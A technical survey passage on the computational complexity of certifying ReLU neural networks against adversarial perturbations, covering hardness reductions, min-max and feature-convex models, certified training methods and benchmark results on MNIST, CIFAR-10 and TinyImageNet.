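This works only if the inputs are whole numbers. When every input is ½, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, so every unit outputs 0 even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues therefore add the term ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a small ε, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. They intend this to force x close to 0 or 1, but as printed, the condition holds for every x between 0 and 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses a term that works, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

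These parts combine into a single margin on the box [0, 1]ᵈ:

g(x) = Σ_clauses ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) + Σ_k [x_k − ReLU(2x_k − 1)] − ½.

If the formula has a solution, both sums are zero at that solution and p* = −½. If it has no solution, rounding any choice of inputs to the nearest whole numbers gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Let s be the second sum, which is the total distance of the inputs from their nearest whole numbers. Before rounding, the literals of that clause added up to at most s, so its unit outputs at least 1 − s. The two sums together are therefore at least 1, and p* is at least ½.

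The model is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution. The network has one hidden layer, with a unit for each clause, a unit for each variable and one more for the sum of the inputs.

The hardness of verification does not depend on the attack set being a box. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output on every attack set that contains an open set. The shape of the set doesn't matter when the network has no biases, because such a network satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ ≥ 0. If it is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin.

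### Short certificates

An attack is a short proof that a network is not robust, because anyone can check it by running the network, but robustness seems to have no equally short proof. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that six related problems for ReLU networks, including one that limits how steeply the output may change, are coNP-complete. They are therefore as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs.

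If every robust ReLU network had a polynomial-length certificate checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Unless NP = coNP, some robust networks therefore have no such certificate, however long one searches. Branch and bound, for example, produces a proof whose cases are each easy to check, so under the same assumption the number of cases must grow faster than any polynomial for some robust networks.

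### Converting a network to min-max form

The min-max programme computes p* in time polynomial in the size of the min-max function. If a procedure could turn every ReLU network into a min-max function in polynomial time, that function would have polynomial size, and the programme would then solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. So no such procedure exists unless P = NP.

Anderson and colleagues suggest, as future work, finding more efficient min-max representations or estimates of arbitrary ReLU networks. Any exact method must be slow on some networks. The same is true of estimates with an error below ½, because p* in the 3-SAT construction is either −½ or at least ½.

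This argument allows for the possibility that every network has a small min-max form that is merely hard to find. A direct argument excludes that, with no assumption about P and NP. Let

f(x) = −(|x₁| + … + |x_d|).

A network with one hidden layer of 2d ReLU units computes f(x) = −(|x₁| + … + |x_d|), since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Any min-max form writes f as the minimum of convex pieces, so at every point some piece equals f. At the 2ᵈ points whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, f equals −d. If the same piece equaled f at two of these points, then by convexity it would be at most −d at their midpoint. But the two points differ in at least one coordinate, which is 0 at the midpoint, so f is at least −(d − 1) there. The piece would then be less than f, which is impossible because f is the minimum of all the pieces. Any min-max form of f therefore needs at least 2ᵈ pieces.

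Every min-max form of f therefore has at least 2ᵈ convex pieces, and 2ᵈ are enough, with one affine function for each pattern of signs. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the network has 1,568 hidden units and its smallest min-max form has about 10²³⁶ pieces.

Approximating f on the box [−1, 1]ᵈ still takes exponentially many pieces, even if the error is allowed to be almost an eighth of the function's range. For any error below ½, the same argument gives 2ᵈ pieces. For larger errors, coding theory guarantees more than 2^(0.18d) sign patterns of which any two differ in at least a quarter of their coordinates, and each of these patterns still needs its own piece.

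### Which hidden units create the pieces

The function |x₁| + … + |x_d| is a single convex piece with 2ᵈ affine parts. A linear programme can describe it with only d extra variables t_k, constrained by t_k ≥ x_k and t_k ≥ −x_k. A large number of affine parts is therefore not always an obstacle, but each additional convex piece adds another programme to solve.

In a network with one hidden layer, only the units with negative output weights increase the number of convex pieces. A term v·ReLU(z) is convex in the input if v > 0. If v < 0, it is the smaller of 0 and vz. Choosing either 0 or vz for each of the k units with negative weights gives at most 2ᵏ convex pieces, and a short linear programme describes each of them. If a network has thousands of units with positive output weights and ten with negative ones, solving at most 1,024 linear programmes gives its exact minimum over a polytope.

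### A large min-max form can be easy to minimise

The function f above needs 2ᵈ pieces, but minimising it over a box is trivial. Each term depends on one coordinate, so we can set each coordinate to whichever end of its interval is further from zero.

The triangle relaxation also gives the exact answer. On an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper sides of the triangles for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to the straight line joining the ends of the graph of |x|. The relaxed minimum is therefore at one of those ends, where the relaxation has no error. One linear programme solves the problem without case splitting.

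By contrast, the min-max form of the two-unit network from the first section has four pieces and gives p* = 0.5, while the triangle relaxation returns −0.5. The number of convex pieces thus predicts how long the min-max programme will take to solve, but not how hard the certification problem is for other methods.

### Why only one direction is easy

Another translation of 3-SAT proves that maximising a min-max function is NP-hard, even though minimising it is easy. Each clause becomes a convex piece equal to the largest of its three literals, and g is the minimum of these pieces. For example, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes max(x₁, x₂, 1 − x₃).

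On the box [0, 1]ᵈ, the maximum of g is 1 if the formula has a solution, because every clause then contains a literal equal to 1. Otherwise the maximum is ½. Setting every input to ½ gives g = ½. If g(x) were above ½ at some x, every clause would contain a literal above ½, and rounding the inputs would make all of these literals true, so the formula would have a solution.

This function has one piece per clause and three affine parts per piece, so it is about the same size as the formula. Finding its minimum takes one small linear programme per clause, but deciding whether its maximum is 1 or ½ solves 3-SAT.

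Anderson and colleagues certify predictions of only one class, and their polynomial-time guarantee depends on this restriction. To certify an input in the other class, one must show that the maximum of g over the attack set is negative.

They leave models with several outputs, which face the same difficulty, to future work. The margin of class A over class B is the negative of the margin of B over A, so certifying predictions of both classes requires small min-max forms for a function and for its negative. One form can be much larger than the other. For example, the function |x₁| + … + |x_d| is a single convex piece, but its negative needs 2ᵈ pieces.

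Requiring both forms to be small also limits how complicated the model can be. Suppose g is the minimum of m convex pieces and −g is the minimum of m′ convex pieces. Then g is also the maximum of m′ concave functions. Each convex piece is never below g and each concave function is never above it, so the difference between any such pair is convex and nonnegative, and the set where it is zero is convex. On that set, g equals both functions, so it is both convex and concave and must be affine. The sets from all mm′ pairs together cover the whole space. With 100 pieces in each form, the model can have at most 10,000 affine regions.

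### Testing membership in the cone

As Brown and colleagues note, the hardness of their completely positive programme lies entirely in the cone. It affects certificates as well as solutions, because the dual of the programme replaces the positive semidefinite matrix of an ordinary semidefinite certificate with a copositive one. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, the work that introduced the factorised solver described earlier, note that testing copositivity is coNP-complete. A problem about graphs shows why it is hard. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and 0 elsewhere, let I be the identity matrix and let J be the matrix of all ones. Then

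k(I + A) − J

is copositive exactly when the graph has no k + 1 nodes that are all unconnected to one another.

If such nodes exist, let v be the vector with a 1 for each of them and 0 elsewhere. Then vᵀ(k(I + A) − J)v equals k(k + 1) − (k + 1)², which is negative, so the matrix is not copositive.

Now suppose no such nodes exist, and take any nonnegative v whose entries add up to 1. Moving weight between two connected nodes changes vᵀ(I + A)v linearly, so we can move all the weight of one node onto the other without raising the value. Repeating this leaves weight only on nodes that are unconnected to one another, of which there are at most k. The value is then the sum of the squares of at most k numbers that add up to 1, so it is at least 1/k. Hence k·vᵀ(I + A)v ≥ 1 = vᵀJv, and the matrix is copositive.

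Finding the largest set of mutually unconnected nodes in a graph is NP-hard and can be reduced to testing copositivity, so no polynomial-time test for copositivity exists unless P = NP. An exact dual solution of the completely positive programme can therefore be short and correct but still hard to check.

### Gaps and branches

A semidefinite relaxation avoids this problem because a computer can solve it and check its certificates in polynomial time. But unless P = NP, it must leave a gap on some networks. On the 3-SAT margins above, the gap must sometimes be at least 1, since if it were always smaller, we could distinguish p* = −½ from p* ≥ ½ and so solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Multiplying the output weights by a constant makes the gap as large as we like.

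This also applies to the doubly nonnegative relaxation and to every fixed level of Parrilo's hierarchy. The doubly nonnegative relaxation gives nearly perfect results on small random networks, but those networks are probably unlike the ones on which it fails.

In branch and bound, the hardness lies in the number of cases, which is often far below the worst case. Katz and colleagues' solver, which splits on the signs of units, verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units, and the depth of nested splits stayed well below 300. Running time depended strongly on the size of the attack set. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1.

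| Approach | Size of the problem | Time to solve a problem of that size | Where the hardness lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max programme | sometimes exponential | polynomial | number of convex pieces |
| Completely positive programme | polynomial | NP-hard | membership in the cone |
| Semidefinite relaxation | polynomial | polynomial | relaxation gap |
| Branch and bound | polynomial for each case | polynomial for each case | number of cases |

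Zhang and colleagues compare the completely positive programme with mixed-integer programming, a common form of exact search. They argue that only the completely positive programme offers useful approximations before reaching an exact solution, through Parrilo's hierarchy. This overstates the difference, because a branch-and-bound search that stops early still gives a valid lower bound. The hierarchy is easier to plan for, though, because the size of each level is known in advance, while the number of cases a search must examine is not.

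For a min-max model trained directly, the number of pieces is a design choice, but a small model can represent fewer functions.

### Whether networks with one hidden layer are an exception

In a footnote, Anderson and colleagues credit Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, with a polynomial-time solution for two-layer ReLU models (one hidden layer). Awasthi and colleagues' method is approximate, and they do not claim an exact polynomial-time solution for all such models, which would imply P = NP.

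Their main guarantee is for classifiers whose margin is a quadratic polynomial in n inputs. With high probability, the algorithm either finds an attack within C√(log n)·δ, for some constant C, or proves that no attack exists within δ. It solves a semidefinite relaxation, in which each coordinate of the perturbation becomes a vector, and turns these vectors back into numbers with a random projection. On average, the resulting perturbation reduces the margin at least as much as any perturbation within δ, but its coordinates may be too large by a factor of about √(log n). If the nearest attack lies between these two distances, the algorithm may return either answer.

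For a network with one hidden layer, they rewrite each ReLU with absolute values. The adversary then maximises

‖c₂ + Az‖₁ + c₁·z − ‖β + Bz‖₁ + c₀

over perturbations z with entries between −δ and δ. The rows of A come from hidden units that lower the margin when their output grows, and the rows of B come from the others. If A is zero, the problem is a linear programme. This agrees with the count of convex pieces above, where only units with negative output weights create new pieces.

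When A is not zero, their relaxation still gives a valid certificate if its optimal value is negative. But their theorem for networks is conditional on a good enough approximation algorithm for this problem. They can guarantee such an approximation when the relaxation's solution meets certain conditions, which one can check only after solving the relaxation. They call this unsatisfactory and leave open whether a guarantee can be based on the network itself.

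Awasthi and colleagues tested how well the method finds attacks. On an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units and perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, it found attacks for 297 of 300 images on which a standard gradient-based attack had succeeded, and for 244 of 800 images on which that attack had failed. Each semidefinite programme took about 200 seconds.

### Networks with few inputs

Certification is tractable when both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple algorithm that lists the regions on which the network is affine and solves a linear programme on each. In d dimensions, the n units of the first hidden layer divide the input space into at most about nᵈ regions. Each further hidden layer can divide every region into about nᵈ smaller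 ones, so with h hidden layers the running time is nʰᵈ times a polynomial in the length of the input.

A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 regions, although its units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns. Its min-max form is also small, since each pattern that occurs needs only one convex piece.

The bound grows quickly with depth. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, which gives a bound of 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Verifiers still handle these networks because they rule out large parts of the input space without listing the regions.

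Froese and colleagues show that, even for one hidden layer, the number of inputs probably has to affect the exponent of the running time, not just a constant factor. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. Computer scientists believe that the exponent for this problem must grow with k.

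The network has one input per colour. Each node of the graph has its own whole number, and the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a node of the right colour. For each pair of colours, it adds another spike wherever the sum of the two inputs equals the sum for a pair of connected nodes. Every pair of numbers must therefore have a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Three ReLU units produce each spike.

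If the graph contains the required nodes, all the spikes line up and the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise the output is at least 1 lower. An algorithm whose exponent did not grow with the number of inputs, d, would therefore solve the graph problem. The exponential time hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n). Under this hypothesis, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d, so listing the regions is close to the best possible worst-case method for a fixed number of layers.

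### Networks with one input

The number of convex pieces a network needs can grow exponentially with its depth, even if it has only one input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on [0, 1]. Applying it L times takes L hidden layers of two units each and gives a zigzag with 2^(L−1) + 1 zeros. No two zeros can share a convex piece, because a convex function that is 0 at both points is at most 0 between them, where the zigzag is somewhere positive. With L = 20, the network has 40 hidden units and needs at least 524,289 convex pieces.

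The zigzag is easy to minimise, but some other deep networks with one input are not. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single input in [0, 1] and only four units per hidden layer.

The construction stores a whole 3-SAT assignment in the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Using only these two digits leaves gaps between the valid numbers, where the network's output can change gradually as it reads a digit. With ordinary binary digits, the output would have to jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½ to read the first digit, which is impossible for a ReLU network because it is continuous.

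An adversary can still choose a number that encodes no assignment. To exclude such inputs, Bournez and colleagues apply a small width-two subnetwork n times, once for each variable. Its final output is zero only when the input is close to one of the 2ⁿ valid numbers. The rest of the network reads the digits one at a time and checks the clauses. These later layers can magnify a small error exponentially, so the subnetwork's outputs for valid and invalid inputs must differ enough to remain distinguishable.

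A network with one unit per layer can only compute a monotone function with polynomially many affine pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. The complexity for two or three units per layer is still unknown when the input can be any number in [0, 1]. If the input must be a valid encoding, the problem is NP-complete with three units per layer.

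## Whether models built for exact certification are good enough to use

Converting a trained ReLU network to min-max form can require exponentially many convex pieces, so Anderson and colleagues train small min-max models from the start. These models have exact certificates but may be less accurate than ordinary networks. The two published experiments are too small to show how much less accurate. Researchers have run much larger experiments on ordinary ReLU networks trained to be easy to certify. Verifiers are already close to exact on those networks, but the networks are often inaccurate.

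### A braking controller

In the first experiment, two cars approach an intersection. One travels east at constant speed, and a learned policy controls the other, which travels north. The policy receives the position and speed of both cars, and its output is negated and clipped to between −1 and 1 to give the northbound car's acceleration. The policy is a min-max function with ten convex pieces of ten affine parts each, so it has only 500 parameters. Anderson and colleagues trained it to imitate 500 trajectories of a hand-written expert, which stops just short of the intersection, waits for the other car to pass and then accelerates as hard as it can.

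They then certified that the car brakes whenever the other car is approaching or inside the intersection. These states form a four-dimensional box, and they trimmed edges where the training data might be missing. The car brakes when the policy's output is positive, and its minimum over the box is positive. They also fixed the northbound car's position and speed and computed the weakest braking that any state of the other car could cause. This guaranteed braking is stronger when the northbound car is faster or closer to the intersection.

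A car that is guaranteed to brake may still not stop in time. At the far end of the box, the car is 2.15 units from the intersection and may have a speed of 1.9, so it needs a deceleration of about 0.84 to stop before the intersection. If it is moving that fast less than 1.8 units away, even the maximum deceleration of 1 is too weak. Ruling out a collision would require a certificate for whole trajectories.

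A useful controller must also start moving once the road is clear. Certifying that requires the maximum of the policy's output, which is hard to compute for min-max functions. The policy has only four inputs and 500 parameters, so exact search could probably find either the minimum or the maximum, since general verifiers already solve every competition problem on much larger collision-avoidance networks. The experiment shows how to use a min-max certificate in control, but the problem is too easy to require one.

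### Telling threes from eights

The second experiment compares the min-max method with the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN. The task is to distinguish handwritten threes from eights in MNIST and certify that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot make the model classify a three as an eight. The min-max model has 15 convex pieces of 15 affine parts each. For α,β-CROWN, Anderson and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the smallest size that gave comparable accuracy on unperturbed images. Certifying one image at one radius took an average of 0.48 seconds with the min-max method and 3.67 seconds with α,β-CROWN. The min-max model also had larger certified radii.

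Because the two methods certified different models, the larger radii don't show that one verifier is better. α,β-CROWN is complete, so whenever its search finishes, it certifies every image on which the network is robust. If all the searches finished, the ReLU network was less robust, and no other verifier could have certified more. If some timed out, the verifier accounts for part of the difference. Running strong attacks on both models would help separate these explanations.

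Anderson and colleagues also trained both models on adversarial examples, but with perturbations of up to 0.05 for the min-max model and 0.3 for the ReLU network. The maximum perturbation size in training affects both accuracy and robustness, so the architecture may not be the main cause of the difference in results. The min-max model is also larger, with about 177,000 parameters compared with 79,000 for the ReLU network. A ReLU network trained for certification would have been a fairer baseline, because adversarial training tends to produce networks that are hard to certify.

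The min-max experiment leaves out ℓ∞-distance nets, a strong competitor that the same research group had already tested on these two digits in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Each unit in these networks measures the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector. A small change in the input changes this distance by at most the size of the change, so the margin gives a certificate. In the 2023 tests, these networks had exceptionally large certified ℓ∞ radii, and finding a radius took 0.138 seconds.

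In that earlier work, α,β-CROWN took about 6.1 seconds per problem on MNIST images with 784 pixels, and about the same on malware images with 262,144 pixels. Fixed start-up time may therefore account for much of its running time on small networks. If so, the ratio of 3.67 to 0.48 is a poor guide to how the methods scale. Anderson and colleagues leave a fuller comparison of expressiveness and complexity to future work.

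### Feature-convex classifiers

Pfrommer and colleagues designed an even faster certificate for tasks where only one class needs protection, such as spam filtering. Their classifier predicts the protected class when g(φ(x)) > 0, where g is convex and φ is a simple feature map whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input.

A convex function never falls below its tangent planes. If the adversary changes x by δ, then φ(x) moves by at most L‖δ‖, so

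g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − L‖∇g(φ(x))‖∗‖δ‖.

The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < g(φ(x)) / (L‖∇g(φ(x))‖∗).

Computing this radius takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The argument doesn't work for the other class, because a convex function can rise arbitrarily far above its tangent planes.

The formula is fast but not exact. Let g(x) = x² − 1, with no feature map, and take the input x = 3. There, g is 8 and its slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6 ≈ 1.33, but the nearest point where the prediction changes is x = 1, at a distance of 2. Without a feature map, the classifier is a single convex piece, so one convex programme could find its exact radius.

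Pfrommer and colleagues make g convex by using a ReLU network whose weights are nonnegative after the first layer, except on direct connections from the input. Without a feature map, the inputs that such a model assigns to the unprotected class form a convex set. To test whether this is too restrictive, they tried to reconstruct every cat in the CIFAR-10 training set as a weighted average of the 5,000 dogs, and every dog as a weighted average of the cats. All the reconstructions were poor, which implies that some convex classifier separates the training images perfectly.

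The classifier that Pfrommer and colleagues trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on training images and 57.3% on test images when cats were the protected class, and 77.2% and 63.9% when dogs were. Guessing would give about 50%. They see room for better training methods, but the existence of a perfect fit is weak evidence that such models could generalise, because they also prove that random points with random labels are almost surely separable when there are at least as many dimensions as points. The proof uses a flat hyperplane, which has no predictive value for new random points.

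The main experiment, on cats and dogs, used the feature map φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the mean of each colour channel. This map raises accuracy but generally lowers the certified radii. The other tasks were distinguishing two MNIST digits, shirts from T-shirts, and one malware family from others.

The results depend on the norm. For ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change over all pixels, the certified radii matched or exceeded those of all competing methods on all four tasks. On malware, they were about 100 times larger than those from randomised smoothing, which certifies, with high probability, a classifier's average prediction under random noise. Each malware pixel encodes one byte, so a radius of r covers arbitrary changes to r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues warn that this is mainly illustrative, since reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes at once.

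For ℓ2 attacks, the radii were generally slightly smaller than those from smoothing with Gaussian noise. For ℓ∞ attacks, they were comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN but well below those of ℓ∞-distance nets on digits and shirts. On cats and dogs, ℓ∞-distance nets did no better than guessing. The results differ between norms because the denominator of the formula contains only the greatest sensitivity to any one feature for an ℓ1 attack, but the sum of all the sensitivities for an ℓ∞ attack. Each certificate took less than three milliseconds.

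### Why tighter relaxations can train worse models

Most work on certifiable image classifiers keeps ordinary ReLU networks but changes how they are trained. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the attack set, then minimises that bound. A tighter relaxation should work better because its bound is closer to the true worst-case loss.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with each of five relaxations at a radius of 0.3, and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. The loosest relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a separate range for every unit and ignores all dependencies between units. The crude bound of −1.5 on the two-unit network in the first section is an example. The tightest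 is CROWN, the form of bound propagation that α,β-CROWN builds on, and the other three lie in between. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation can certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable units only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals for hidden units, CROWN for the output) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
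| DeepZ (two parallel lines around each unstable unit) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP also came first in all but one test on three other datasets. The exception was a network for clothing images, on which CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

The problem is the optimisation. If one relaxation is always tighter than another, it certifies every image the looser one does when both are applied to the same weights. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter relaxation could never give a worse result. But training with hBox, which is always tighter than IBP, still produced worse models, so gradient descent must have found worse weights.

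They offer two explanations. The first is that some relaxations make the training loss discontinuous. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is a trainable parameter. The true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by 0 if the unit's input range extends further below zero than above it, and by x + w if it extends further above. As w rises past 0, CROWN switches from the first line to the second, and the lower bound on the output drops from 1 to 0. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and its gradient does not reflect that a small decrease in w would restore the bound to 1.

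The second explanation is the bounds' sensitivity to changes in the weights. As training shifts the first layer's weights along a line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN and DeepZ bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The loss computed from CROWN or DeepZ bounds can therefore have many poor local optima.

IBP is continuous and not sensitive, whereas DeepZ is continuous but sensitive and hBox is not sensitive but discontinuous. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but improving one property often worsened another, and no modified relaxation beat IBP. These results fit the explanations, but the relaxations differ in too many ways to isolate either cause.

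Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They replaced the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. This average is continuous even where the original loss jumps. In one comparison, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 91.2% with IBP and 90.0% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. With their faster smoothing method, certified accuracy fell to 90.5% with IBP and rose to 91.9% with DeepPoly.

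The reversal supports the view that a badly behaved loss causes the paradox. In practice, though, smoothed DeepPoly beats ordinary IBP by only 0.7 percentage points. The amount of smoothing also has to be chosen carefully, because too little leaves the jumps in place and too much removes the minimum that training should find. Mao and colleagues suggest developing training methods for multi-neuron relaxations, which can exactly bound some functions that single-neuron relaxations cannot.

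### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

The leading training methods for ReLU networks in 2026 still use IBP, but they combine it with adversarial training. They typically minimize a weighted average of the loss on an adversarial example and the IBP bound on the worst-case loss. This average is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier computes them after training.

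*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) adds a teacher network trained only on adversarial examples. Its method, AD-CERT, trains a second network to match the teacher's predictions on clean images when given attacked versions of them, while also reducing the IBP loss. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and α,β-CROWN certifies. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly under a standard set of strong attacks, so it is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

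| Benchmark and radius | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, under attack | AD-CERT, certified | Teacher, clean | Teacher, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 88.7% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 73.6% | 42.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 46.8% | 33.2% |

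A perfect verifier could raise these certified accuracies by at most 3.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy falls by much more, almost 20 points for CIFAR-10 with the larger radius. The main obstacle for these networks is therefore training a model that is both accurate and robust.

A comparison with a newer verifier supports the same conclusion. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests a cone-based relaxation against α,β-CROWN on small networks with certified training. On one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, both verifiers certified 39.5% of 200 images, equal to the accuracy under attack. At radius 1/255, the new verifier certified 50% and α,β-CROWN 49%, with an upper limit of 51%. On average across training methods, the new verifier certified more CIFAR-10 images but took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

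The teachers are more accurate but much harder to certify. Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and obtained no certificates. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a similar test on 500 images per benchmark. Branch and bound certified 1.2% of the images for a CIFAR-10 teacher at radius 2/255, and 64.4% for the student network that had learned from it. The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, with 17.4% certified for the teacher and 32.6% for the student.

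Progress on ReLU networks has been slow at the larger CIFAR-10 radius. Plain IBP training reaches 35.3% there, about half a point below AD-CERT. The confidence intervals in De Palma's repeated runs at this radius extend 0.3 to 0.7 points on either side, so the difference could be chance. But at 2/255, IBP reaches 56.0% and AD-CERT 65.1%. One of the networks trained for the 2026 verification competition reached 66.0%.

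Tuning also affects the rankings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for each method's best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They often beat the published results just by choosing better settings, and found that recent advances were smaller than reported, especially at larger radii. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates.

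Building certifiability into the architecture can work better than training a ReLU network for it. SortNet, whose outputs cannot change by more than its input does in the ℓ∞ norm, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, more than four points above AD-CERT. But it is well below AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 (56.9%) and on TinyImageNet (18.2%). De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at radius 8/255.

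Min-max models also have an architecture designed to be certifiable, but Anderson and colleagues did not test them on any of these benchmarks. An exact certificate would be of little use for a model with low accuracy. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma's best method classifies 28.6% of clean images correctly and certifies 14.1% at radius 1/255, which is far too low for most practical uses. The case for certifiable models is stronger on easier tasks, such as MNIST, where AD-CERT loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.
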